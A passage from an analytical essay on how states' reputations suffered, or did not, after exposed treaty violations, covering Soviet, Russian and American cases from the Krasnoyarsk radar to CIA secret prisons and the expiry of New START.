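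The confession proved that Soviet diplomats had misled the Americans for six years. On a simple theory of reputation it should have damaged Moscow badly, yet a senior State Department official called it encouraging and told the Los Angeles Times that greater frankness would bring greater confidence. Shevardnadze listed the gains for his parliament. The decision saved the ABM Treaty, opened the way to START, and gave Moscow the moral right to complain about the American radars in Greenland and England. (Washington maintained that the treaty allowed it to modernise those, because radars had stood on both sites before 1972.)

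Some Americans were annoyed that Moscow got off so lightly. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Illusions Shattered in Snows of Kranoyarsk*, argued that people should now presume the Soviet Union guilty of the other violations of which Washington had accused it, which is roughly what a theory of general reputation would recommend. The article also accused prominent supporters of arms control, including Paul Warnke and George Kennan, of having defended the radar or played down its importance. According to Krepon, however, Warnke testified to Congress at least twice that the radar was a violation, and Kennan criticised Moscow in print.

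Guzman's thresholds explain the mild reaction better. By 1989 hardly anybody in Washington believed the space-tracking story, so the admission revealed little new about the breach. A Soviet minister's public criticism of his own army was a surprise, and it raised American expectations of his government. Brewster's point about short-lived governments also fits, because officials who had planned the radar under Leonid Brezhnev took the blame. But Gorbachev's government had defended the radar for four years, and Washington treated that leniently.

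Moscow lost the money it spent building and dismantling the radar, and it never got a working warning station. It bore these losses even though nobody could have forced it to comply. There is little sign that damaged trust caused a separate loss, apart from any delay to START that came from linking the treaty to the radar.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. The United States had already given up its own. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the two superpowers removed on-site verification from the British draft of the treaty, and that at about the same time the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under Biopreparat, a nominally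 civilian organisation. In a crisis, its reserve factories could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year.

According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a paper from the US National Defense University, Soviet officials classified their biological weapons programme more highly than even their nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. They clearly thought exposure would harm them. That led them to put more effort into secrecy, but it doesn't appear to have made them consider obeying the treaty.

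In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter, killing at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the story came out. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a brief report that October, and British and West German papers picked it up early in 1980. American analysts then re-examined satellite images from the previous spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant. Moscow blamed tainted meat. A paper in the Meselson Archive at Harvard records that Moscow refused to discuss the outbreak with Washington in any detail, on the grounds that it was an internal health matter.

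These signs were suggestive, but much weaker evidence than a photograph of a radar. Anthrax occurs naturally around Sverdlovsk and livestock had died of it, so the meat story was not absurd. The convention also permits defensive research, which might have caused a small leak. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence, and he doubted the official American view. He distrusted second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The same intelligence agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain", a charge that later proved unfounded.

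In April 1988 Soviet scientists presented the tainted-meat explanation at meetings in the United States that Meselson had arranged. He called it "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. By 1993 he had examined autopsy slides and mapped where the victims had been. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues showed that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant. The Soviet lie had kept the cause of the outbreak an open question among serious scientists for more than a decade.

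The American accusation over the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak cost Moscow little in the 1980s. It joined a long American list of Soviet violations and worsened relations already damaged by the invasion of Afghanistan, but it is hard to find an agreement that the Soviet Union lost because of it. Reagan's government linked START to the Krasnoyarsk radar, which had never operated, but set no such condition over the anthrax outbreak.

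### Protests in private

Western governments stopped doubting in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes Soviet papers that show what followed. Britain quietly shared Pasechnik's account with Washington. Bush met Gorbachev at Malta five weeks after the defection and did not mention the account. In March 1990, a British defence minister replied to a question in Parliament that the Soviet Union had stated that it was complying with the convention (Hansard, *Chemical and biological weapons*).

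In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry suggested that the government might be slightly more open about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that exchanging information would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having biological weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the idea within days. In this case, concern for reputation worked against compliance. Each denial had made the truth more damaging to admit, because an honest official would have had to expose ten years of lying as well as the weapons.

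The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest about the Soviet biological weapons programme on 14 May 1990. Three days later Baker raised it with Shevardnadze, with only two interpreters present, and in June Bush spoke to Gorbachev about it privately at Camp David. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen such approaches by senior officials between May 1990 and July 1991. He writes that Gorbachev knew of the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed.

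*Biological weapons*, a document in the Meselson Archive, contains Shevardnadze's talking points for an August 1990 meeting with Baker. They begin with an acknowledgment that Soviet "credibility and prestige" were at issue, followed by a denial that the country had biological weapons. To support the denial, he offered visits to any site the Americans had named. Western experts went in January 1991 and came away more suspicious. The private protests hurt Moscow most clearly here, because it had to let foreigners into secret laboratories to maintain a denial they still didn't believe.

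Western leaders had strong reasons to keep quiet. They wanted Gorbachev to accept a united Germany inside NATO, and the American ambassador described him that May as "less a man in control than an embattled leader" (National Security Archive, 2020). A public scandal might have strengthened his opponents in the army and the party. Bush and Thatcher's reasoning here is inferred from the timing, but it is difficult to explain otherwise why they pressed the charge so often and so discreetly.

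The accusation was partly public. In February 1991 Bush reported to Congress, in a passage that Meselson quotes, that the Soviet Union had maintained an active offensive biological weapons programme since the 1930s. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public booklet, had already made the same accusation, so the report contained nothing obviously new. That July, the last month of the approaches Leitenberg counts, Bush signed START with Gorbachev, who he had good reason to think was lying to him about the Biological Weapons Convention.

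### Inspections that lapsed

Boris Yeltsin, who took over in Moscow as the Soviet Union broke up, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the army had deceived him. Early in 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were true. In April he banned the programme by decree, and in May he said publicly that some of his own experts had tried to hide the truth from him. Leitenberg writes that the United States forced the public admission.

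As with the radar, the admission did Moscow little visible harm. Britain and Russia had declared in January that they were opening "a new page" (John Major Archive, *Mr Major’s Joint Declaration with the Russian Federation*, 1992). American and European programmes later helped pay to convert former Biopreparat sites to civilian work. Yeltsin could blame a state that no longer existed, and Western governments wanted him to succeed.

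Britain and the United States did not take Moscow's word on biological weapons. After more defectors reported that work was continuing, the two countries pressed Russia in September 1992 into a joint statement that opened its facilities to inspection. According to the American announcement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors at military sites would have unrestricted access and the right to take samples, interview staff and make recordings. Russia would have similar rights in the other two countries. A senior American official added, in remarks also published by the federation, that Russian visits to civilian laboratories in the United States would depend on how the first visits in Russia went. These strict terms fit Mattes's findings on alliances.

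It was also hard to enforce. The British government reported in Hansard (1994) that British and American experts had visited five sites in Russia by April of that year, all non-military. A working group of officials met twice that year to discuss issues including the rules for visiting military laboratories. Russian negotiators, in Leitenberg's phrase, ran the talks "into the ground", and they ended in 1996. President Clinton appealed to Yeltsin repeatedly, without success. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

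The lapse of the inspections did not make Russia an outcast in biological arms control. In 1998 Clinton and Yeltsin jointly called for a protocol to strengthen the convention (American Presidency Project, *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention*, 1998). That same year a Russian general responsible for biological defence dismissed the Sverdlovsk accident and favoured a theory that saboteurs had tried to discredit the plant. Yeltsin's admission evidently did not commit the defence ministry to the same account.

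Russia did eventually face a financial consequence, ten years after Yeltsin's admission and six after the talks ended. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, reports that in April 2002 the Bush administration refused to certify that Russia was complying with the convention, which held up American money for securing Russia's old weapons. This also hurt the United States, which was funding that work for its own safety.

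### Why the radar came down and the laboratories stayed shut

The radar was less dangerous than the biological programme. It was unfinished, easy to destroy in a war and possibly unsuited to missile defence, whereas the programme had tested 13 agents by 1990. So the seriousness of the breach, one of Guzman's factors, does not explain why Moscow gave way on the radar but not on the biological programme.

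Visibility explains more of the difference between the two cases. Anyone could understand a picture of the Krasnoyarsk radar in the wrong place, and congressmen could walk around inside it. The biological programme used fermenters and laboratories that look much the same whether they make vaccines or weapons. A satellite could also confirm that the radar was gone, so Washington could promise to sign START once that happened. Nobody could have confirmed from outside that the last secret laboratory had closed. If Bush had made START depend on that, the treaty might never have been signed, and he wanted it too.

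Attribution mattered mainly before 1989. In the Sverdlovsk case, the Americans had to show that anthrax had escaped from a military plant, and then that the plant was making weapons. Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, settled both points for the governments that heard him, but they did not press Moscow any harder in public because they lacked the will to use their evidence.

In both cases, Washington could in principle have made START conditional on Soviet compliance, because the treaty remained unsigned until July 1991. The American threat over the radar was stronger because Congress had voted, the president had committed himself, and Moscow feared losing the ABM Treaty. Washington had no equivalent threat over biological weapons. It had destroyed its own stocks and did not want new ones, so Moscow had no reason to fear that the United States would leave the convention and resume production.

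The injured states' responses probably depended most on their other aims. In 1988 the United States could refuse to sign START and lose little, since the treaty was not ready and relations were improving anyway. In 1990 it needed Gorbachev's consent on Germany within months. If an American satellite had first found the Krasnoyarsk radar that spring, Baker might have raised it privately too, though a ten-storey building would have been harder to keep out of the newspapers.

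## Russian denials after 2014

The leaders who admitted to the radar and the biological weapons wanted better relations with the West. Vladimir Putin's government faced three accusations in 2014 and has admitted to only one. In late February and March it took Crimea from Ukraine, using soldiers who it at first claimed were not Russian. On 17 July a missile brought down a Malaysian airliner, flight MH17, over eastern Ukraine. Later that month, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty. The consequences are hard to separate, because anything Russia lost that August had at least three possible causes. The INF accusation is the clearest case because the banned missile had not yet killed anyone.

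### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but it did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) summarises how Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 that Russia had used this exception to disguise its work on the 9M729 cruise missile. Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a distance well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for a weapon meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to a distance under 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they helped Russia develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

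American officials had noticed suspicious activity by 2008 and raised it with Moscow in 2013. The State Department's finding of July 2014 did not identify the missile or cite any evidence. Russian and American officials met in Moscow that September, but the Russian response did not ease American concerns, according to *Russia's Compliance with the INF Treaty* (Woolf 2014). Washington released the missile's designation only in late 2017, and Coats explained the tests a year later. Washington had privately given Moscow more detail, including the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but for more than three years the public had almost nothing to check the accusation against.

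Russia denied having any such missile until the United States named it. It then acknowledged the 9M729 but claimed that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, called the American claims "fabrications". In January 2019 the defence ministry showed foreign military attachés the missile's canister and said the new version was longer because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. Officials from NATO countries did not attend, and the United States pointed out that looking at the canister could not establish the missile's range.

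Russia in turn accused the United States of breaking the treaty with target missiles for defence tests, armed drones, and the Mk-41 launchers at a missile defence site in Romania, which Russia believed could fire cruise missiles. The complaint about the launchers was the most serious. In August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a land-based cruise missile from a Mk-41 launcher on a trailer, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said the launchers in Romania were configured differently, but Russia couldn't verify this from outside.

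Shortly before the display, Russian diplomats had reportedly proposed that Russia demonstrate that the 9M729 couldn't fly farther than the treaty allowed, in exchange for the United States demonstrating that its launchers in Romania couldn't fire cruise missiles. Washington refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. It had a reasonable technical objection, since a test flight can't prove that a missile is unable to reach 1,000 kilometres. Still, the refusal let Moscow present itself as the side offering transparency. Even if the launchers in Romania violated the treaty, Russia would have been entitled to complain or withdraw, but not to build a forbidden missile in secret.

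NATO members took more than four years to endorse the finding in full. At their summit in July 2018, they said only that a Russian violation was the most plausible assessment. In October, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. The allies did not conclude that the 9M729 violated it until December, in a statement that the British government published as *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*. By then they had more evidence, but they also had a reason to show unity with Trump, who was leaving the treaty anyway. On the same day, the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply and said it would otherwise start to withdraw.

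Even then the allies did little. In June 2019 their defence ministers mentioned exercises, intelligence and air defences as possible responses, but NATO ruled out new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe and said it would not "mirror what Russia does". The United States mainly responded in kind, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019.

Russia had more difficulty persuading third parties. In December 2018 it asked the UN General Assembly to pass a resolution supporting the INF Treaty, but the Assembly rejected it by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions. This result fits Roberts's observation about indifferent neighbours well, because most governments had no stake in a dispute over missiles in Europe and didn't choose a side.

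Concern for its reputation may still have influenced Russia, though not towards compliance. In *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Acton (2014) noted that Moscow had complained about the treaty for a decade and had threatened to leave. He thought it had probably stayed because it expected withdrawal to cause serious diplomatic damage. A government that wants a banned weapon but fears the blame for leaving has a reason to cheat and deny it. Acton warned that an American withdrawal would do Moscow "a big favor". Five years later Michael Krepon, who saw the Krasnoyarsk radar as a precedent for the missile, wrote on Arms Control Wonk that Trump's withdrawal had allowed blame to be spread around. Krepon also suggested, while admitting that he was speculating, that Russian generals wanted back what Gorbachev had given up in 1987.

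The best public evidence against Russia's claim that the 9M729 has a range of 480 kilometres came from the war in Ukraine. According to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), a Ukrainian official counted 23 launches of the missile between August and October 2025, and a military source said that one had flown over 1,200 kilometres. That figure depends on an unnamed source from a country at war, but Reuters also reviewed pictures of fragments marked 9M729 from a village more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory, and an independent missile expert found the parts consistent with the weapon. Russia could have improved the missile since 2019, so the pictures don't prove its range at that time, but they make the 480-kilometre figure very hard to believe.

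This stronger evidence had no visible effect on Russia's relations with Washington. The Moscow Times (2025) also reported that the White House did not answer questions about the strikes. The treaty was no longer in force, the war was in its fourth year, and Trump was trying to negotiate with Putin.

### A treaty extended with the same government

Eighteen months after the INF Treaty collapsed over Russian cheating, the United States and Russia extended New START without changing its terms. The 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and was due to expire on 5 February 2021. President Biden took office two weeks before that deadline and agreed with Putin to extend the treaty for five years, the longest period it allowed.

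This seems to count against Guzman's theory, which predicts the most damage in the field of the breach. Washington did not make the extension depend on the 9M729 either, although it had held up START over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Acton had argued in 2014 that linkage would be a mistake. New START's inspections and data exchanges were the United States' best means of following Russia's nuclear programme, because the Russian press disclosed so little. Russia was also developing a missile that could carry many warheads, so without the treaty it could have expanded its arsenal fairly cheaply. Acton concluded that worse relations made the treaty more important to the United States.

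Distrust can raise the value of a treaty with good inspections. New START allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year, whereas inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001. Biden could doubt Putin's honesty and still want inspectors to count Russian warheads. The extension of New START shows that Washington still accepted Russia as a treaty partner after the INF breach, but not that it trusted Russia as much as before.

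The terms for a new agreement might have been stricter. In October 2020 the Trump administration offered a shorter extension if both sides froze their total stocks of warheads, including types that New START didn't cover. Moscow accepted a one-year freeze but refused additional conditions, while Washington wanted the freeze verified. The Senate would also have had to approve any replacement treaty. Biden instead extended New START, which required no vote, so nobody knows whether the missile would have prevented a new treaty.

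### Crimea and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited a large nuclear arsenal, which it agreed to give up. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in return to respect Ukraine's existing borders and not to use force against it. The memorandum set no penalty for breaking these promises and required the signatories only to consult each other if questions arose.

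On 27 February 2014, armed men in green uniforms without badges seized the Crimean parliament. Many carried Russian army weapons, but Putin told reporters on 4 March that they were local self-defence units and that anyone could buy such uniforms in a shop. He annexed the peninsula two weeks later. On 17 April he acknowledged on television that Russian servicemen had backed the local forces, and in a March 2015 documentary he described the night he ordered the operation.

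Russia's denial of its military operation in Crimea fooled few governments, but it had to last only a few weeks. It added to the confusion while Russian troops surrounded Ukrainian bases, and once Russia held Crimea, Putin could claim credit for the operation at home. It is hard to find any penalty for the lie itself. When the United States added sanctions on 28 April, it said it was doing so because Russia had ignored an agreement on eastern Ukraine, reached in Geneva the same day Putin admitted the operation.

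The penalties for the annexation were larger. The other members of the G8, a club of leading industrial countries, excluded Russia in March 2014. NATO suspended practical cooperation, and Western governments began their sanctions with travel bans and asset freezes. In 2015 France cancelled the sale of two warships to Russia and repaid it nearly a billion euros. The cancellation counts as retaliation because France gave up a contract. If France had merely distrusted Russia as a customer, it would have asked for payment in advance, and Russia had already paid most of the price.

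On 27 March 2014, the UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to affirm Ukraine's borders. China and India abstained, and neither joined the sanctions on Russia. In May, Russia signed a 30-year gas contract with China, reportedly worth $400 billion. In 2018, India ordered Russian air defence missiles for more than $5 billion, even though buyers risked sanctions under American law.

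Western governments also kept making agreements with Moscow. Germany and France negotiated a ceasefire with Putin at Minsk in February 2015. Russia helped negotiate the nuclear agreement with Iran that year, and in December a ship carried more than 11 tonnes of Iranian enriched uranium to Russia under its terms. American officials wanted the uranium out of Iran and accepted Russia as its destination, less than two years after the annexation of Crimea. Downs and Jones would expect this, because the pressures behind the annexation had nothing to do with Iran, and Russia had its own reasons for not wanting another nuclear power to its south.

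The loss of trust is clearest in Ukraine. In December 2024, on the thirtieth anniversary of the Budapest Memorandum, Ukraine's foreign ministry announced that after this experience it would accept no substitute for NATO membership. Ukrainian negotiators have since kept asking for guarantees of military help instead of written assurances. This is a reputational cost to Russia, whose promise not to attack again now carries very little weight in a peace negotiation. It is also a cost to the United States and Britain, which signed the memorandum too but did not give Ukraine enough protection.

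Putin argued in March 2014 that a coup had overthrown Ukraine's president, and that Russia had signed no agreements with the new state that emerged. His foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later claimed that the Budapest Memorandum contained only a promise not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Russian officials also cited the referendum held in Crimea under occupation and the West's recognition of Kosovo.

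Lavrov's claim is false, since the promise about borders is in the first article. Putin's claim is little better, because a change of government does not normally cancel a country's treaties, and Russia itself had inherited the Soviet Union's treaties. Russia had also accepted Ukraine's borders in a friendship treaty of 1997. The argument that the memorandum was a weak legal instrument has somewhat more merit. In 2013 the American embassy in Belarus described a parallel memorandum, which gave that country the same assurances, as not legally binding. That ambiguity may have made the broken promise less damaging than a broken treaty, but it does not excuse the use of force, which the UN Charter forbids anyway.

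### Flight MH17

All 298 people on board Flight MH17 died, 196 of them Dutch. Investigators from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine concluded in 2016 that a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile system, had shot the plane down from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. They also found that the launcher had come from Russia and returned there afterwards. In 2018 they used intercepted calls, photographs, videos and witness accounts to trace it to a Russian army brigade based in Kursk. The Netherlands and Australia then formally held Russia responsible.

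Russian officials and the manufacturer of the Buk missile gave explanations for the downing of Flight MH17 that could not all be true. Four days after the crash, the defence ministry suggested that a Ukrainian fighter jet had been close to the airliner. In 2015 the manufacturer agreed that a Buk missile was responsible but said it was launched from an area that Ukraine controlled. In 2018 the ministry produced records that supposedly showed the missile had gone to a Ukrainian unit in 1986, and called some of the videos of the launcher fakes. Russia never admitted that the launcher was its own.

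Russia had one fair complaint about the investigation into the downing of Flight MH17, which was that Ukraine took part and Russia did not. But in July 2015 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution to set up an international tribunal, which could have provided a neutral judge. Eleven members voted for the resolution, and China, Angola and Venezuela abstained.

In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian, in their absence, of murdering everyone aboard Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, and acquitted another Russian. It found that Moscow had controlled the separatists from mid-May 2014. It could not establish who had launched the missile, and thought the missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. In May 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, decided that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons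 against civil aircraft in flight. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights also found Russia responsible and held that its denials had added to the families' suffering. Moscow, which had left the court's jurisdiction in 2022, dismissed the ruling.

The shock of the MH17 crash hurt Russia more than the rulings did. The European Union had hesitated over broad economic sanctions after Crimea, but it agreed on them within two weeks of the crash, well before investigators had finished. The sanctions restricted Russian state banks, arms purchases and oil technology. Russia was also arming the separatists at the time, so the sanctions were partly punishment for the deaths and partly an attempt to stop the fighting. In March 2015 the EU tied their removal to the Minsk agreements, not to any admission about the crash.

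Commercial ties recovered quickly. In September 2015 Royal Dutch Shell, then based in The Hague, joined four other European companies in a plan with Gazprom for a second gas pipeline to Germany. Malaysia had lost the aircraft and 43 of its citizens, yet in 2019 its prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, dismissed the charges against the suspects as politically motivated. A later Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, met Putin in Moscow two days after the ICAO Council's decision.

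Russia failed to win re-election to the ICAO Council in 2022 and again in 2025. MH17 was hardly the main reason, because by the first vote Russia had invaded Ukraine and kept hundreds of aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies. The defeats are therefore weak evidence of the spreading reputational damage that Guzman describes.

### Before and after February 2022

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 cost Russia far more than anything it had done in the previous eight years.

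| Audience | 2014 to 2021 | After February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members | Sanctions, exclusion from the G8 and allied battalions in Poland and the Baltic states, but record gas sales to Europe in 2018 | About $300 billion in frozen reserves, the loss of most of the European gas market, and Finland and Sweden in NATO |
| China | New gas and arms contracts, and abstention over Crimea | Much more trade and repeated joint statements, but no agreement on a large new gas deal by May 2026 |
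| India | New arms orders, and abstention over Crimea | Far larger oil purchases and abstention over the invasion, but a smaller Russian share of its arms imports |
| Negotiations with Washington | The end of the INF Treaty, but New START extended unchanged | New START suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026 |

These losses followed the invasion rather than the exposure of Russian lies, which suggests that lost trust did not drive them. Finland had known about Crimea, MH17 and the missile for years while support there for joining NATO stayed at roughly a quarter. Support passed half within days of the attack. Finns already knew that Russia broke its promises, but they learned from the invasion that it would start a large war against a neighbour. Blandford and Iklé thought this belief would make states arm and form alliances.

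The earlier lies may still have made the reaction in 2022 faster or stronger, but that is difficult to test, and there is one piece of evidence against it. In January 2022 Ryabkov assured the Americans that Russia had no plans to attack Ukraine, while Washington published intelligence that it did. France and Germany doubted the warnings, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. The doubters seem to have relied mostly on their own view that an invasion would do Putin more harm than good, not on his word, but Russia's record had not persuaded them to expect one.

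China's reaction is a useful test of Mercer's theory, because the 9M729 could in principle threaten China too. Acton believed that China was a major reason for Russia's dislike of the INF Treaty. China nevertheless criticised the American withdrawal instead of the missile. Mercer would expect a friendly government to blame the accuser. But the treaty's collapse also gave China an argument against the United States, so its statements may be weak evidence of what it privately thought of Russian promises.

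China has bargained hard since then. Xi and Putin stressed their close ties in May 2026 but did not conclude a big gas deal, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US* (2026). They were still on good terms in November, when they met for the fifth time that year, according to Yeni Şafak's *Xi and Putin meet in Shenzhen a day before Trump trilateral* (2026). Russia had lost most of its European customers and needed China more than China needed its gas. That explains the hard bargaining at least as well as distrust does.

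India is a more ambiguous case. Russia's share of its arms imports fell from 76% in 2009–13 to 58% in 2014–18 and 36% in 2019–23, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Diversifying suppliers is a sign of lost trust, but India was already turning to French, Israeli and American weapons when the decline began. After 2022 it also had to worry that Russian factories supplying the war might not deliver on time. No Indian government has given Crimea, the airliner or the missile as its reason for diversifying.

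### The end of New START

Inspections under New START had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. The United States found it in breach in January 2023. The next month Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Moscow promised to keep to the treaty's limits. According to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), Putin argued that both sides had signed their earlier arms treaties in a climate of trust that no longer existed. In response, Washington withheld data about its own forces.

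In this case it was Russia that practised linkage, making inspections depend on a change in American policy. It objected to American help for Ukraine, including help that it believed had enabled attacks on its bomber bases. The military dispute over Ukraine thus spread to a nuclear treaty that both countries had kept fairly well for a decade. Downs and Jones allow for the possibility that serious security shocks can affect many agreements at once.

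In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the treaty's numerical limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Trump never formally accepted, and Gulf Today (2026) reports that he did not respond. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026. RTVE reports that Washington justified letting it expire by calling it obsolete because it left out China. This was not a complaint about Russian cheating, although Washington could have cited three years without inspections. It may also have had other reasons.

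Russia says the United States dismantled arms control. Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026) quotes military analyst Igor Korotchenko, who blames Washington for refusing to extend New START and claims that Russia is ready for a successor treaty with mutual inspections. Xi Jinping supported part of this account in a joint declaration with Putin in May 2026, in which he also criticised Washington for letting the treaty lapse.

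The United States left the INF Treaty because Russia had broken it. It also let New START's limits lapse when Russia had offered to keep them, but by then Russia had blocked inspections for three years, and its offer covered only the numerical limits. Without inspectors, the United States would have had to rely on satellites and on Putin's word. New START also permitted only one extension, which both sides had used in 2021, so it is misleading to say that the United States refused to extend it.

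### Nuclear talk at Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* describes the meeting as the first discussion of nuclear arms control among leaders since New START expired. The three leaders agreed to hold "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue 'peace declaration' at historic summit* points out that they set no timetable or framework for negotiations.

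The sentence about nuclear war was a minor concession. Russia had endorsed the same words in January 2022, in a joint statement with the other four permanent members of the Security Council (White House, 2022), and invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. Any state can endorse a general principle without giving up much, so Trump's and Xi's willingness to repeat this one with Putin is not evidence of how far they trust him.

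The summit between Trump, Xi and Putin shows how much standing Russia had kept or recovered. *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump met Putin separately, called him "my friend" and had rejected new sanctions on Russia. The three leaders also declared that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction and stressed the immunity of state officials. The court has had an arrest warrant out for Putin since March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Brewster argued that a state can repair its reputation by changing its government, but Russia's position in Washington improved because the American government changed while Putin remained in power. Russia's European neighbours did not change their view of it, and some feared that the three leaders would settle Ukraine's future without them.

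Formal arms control talks are still some way off, partly because of Russia. In October Ryabkov had seen no conditions for resuming arms control talks with Washington, according to RIA Novosti (2026). The day after the summit he called the declaration a possible starting point but told Interfax that there was no basis for expecting formal talks soon, with or without China. He wants any discussion to cover everything that affects the strategic balance, including new military technology. China insists that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts to their arsenals, which each exceed 5,000 warheads, compared with about 600 in its own.

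None of the three governments has publicly named the 9M729 as an obstacle to these talks. Distrust of Russia may matter more once negotiators draft inspection rules, because a limit on the range of land-based missiles would now require a way to check what Russia's mobile launchers can fire.

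## Exposed breaches by the United States and China

The United States and China would be the main parties to any agreement on AI chips, and each has been accused of secretly breaking a promise and has denied it. The United States also had more trust to lose than Russia, because many governments relied on it for protection and intelligence.

### Secret prisons and official denials

In 1994 the United States ratified the Convention against Torture, which forbids torture even in war (Article 2). After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the CIA began holding terrorist suspects in secret prisons abroad, and in August 2002 the Justice Department advised it that ten harsh interrogation techniques would not count as torture. The CIA held 119 people and used the techniques on 39 of them, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Al Nashiri v. Lithuania* (2026), which draws on a US Senate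 inquiry. According to the UN Committee against Torture's *Concluding observations on the combined third to fifth periodic reports* (2014), secret detention in itself violates the convention, so the legal case did not depend on whether a particular technique was torture.

In 2004 the public saw photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and a leaked memo showed how narrowly government lawyers had defined torture. On 2 November 2005 the Washington Post revealed that the CIA was holding captives at a Soviet-era compound in eastern Europe. A congressman had the article reprinted in the Congressional Record (2005) the same day. The government would neither confirm nor deny the report, but President Bush said that month that the United States "does not torture" (Bank and Kolawole, *A Tortured History*, 2005).

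In December, before flying to Germany, Secretary of State Rice (2005) replied to European questions in *Remarks Upon Her Departure for Europe*. She insisted that the United States obeyed its treaty obligations and did not condone torture. She also called intelligence cooperation "a two-way street" and reminded her listeners that American intelligence had saved European lives. European Sources Online's *Rice warns on EU effort to prove secret CIA jails claim* (2005) describes this as a warning that allies could not expect American intelligence and also demand details of American operations, which meant that the accused state was threatening to cooperate less.

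Bush announced the programme's closure in September 2006, and President Obama banned the techniques in January 2009. On 1 August 2014 Obama told reporters that "we tortured some folks". The UN Committee against Torture's *Summary record of the 1264th meeting* (2014) shows that American officials repeated the admission in Geneva that November. Firstpost quotes the State Department's acting legal adviser as saying, "we crossed the line and we take responsibility for that". But the committee complained that there had been few prosecutions, and none for destroying 92 videotapes of interrogations.

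### What allies did about it

Johnson, Mora and Schmidt (2016) argue in *The Strategic Costs of Torture* that the programme badly hurt cooperation with allies. They are critics of the programme, and Mora was the US Navy's chief lawyer at the time. But their examples are concrete, and many come from American diplomatic cables that were never meant for publication.

The Dutch parliament delayed sending troops to Afghanistan until early 2006, and agreed only after the United States gave further assurances about prisoners. Finland's parliament held up a treaty on extradition and legal cooperation from late 2005 until 2007. In Basra, British soldiers released a captured fighter because they had nowhere suitable to keep him and did not trust American or Iraqi forces to treat him humanely. Military lawyers from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand warned Mora in 2005 that cooperation would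 keep declining while the torture continued.

Lost trust explains only part of this. Aiding torture is a crime under British law, and the Finnish constitution forbids torture, so officials also had to worry about breaking their own laws.

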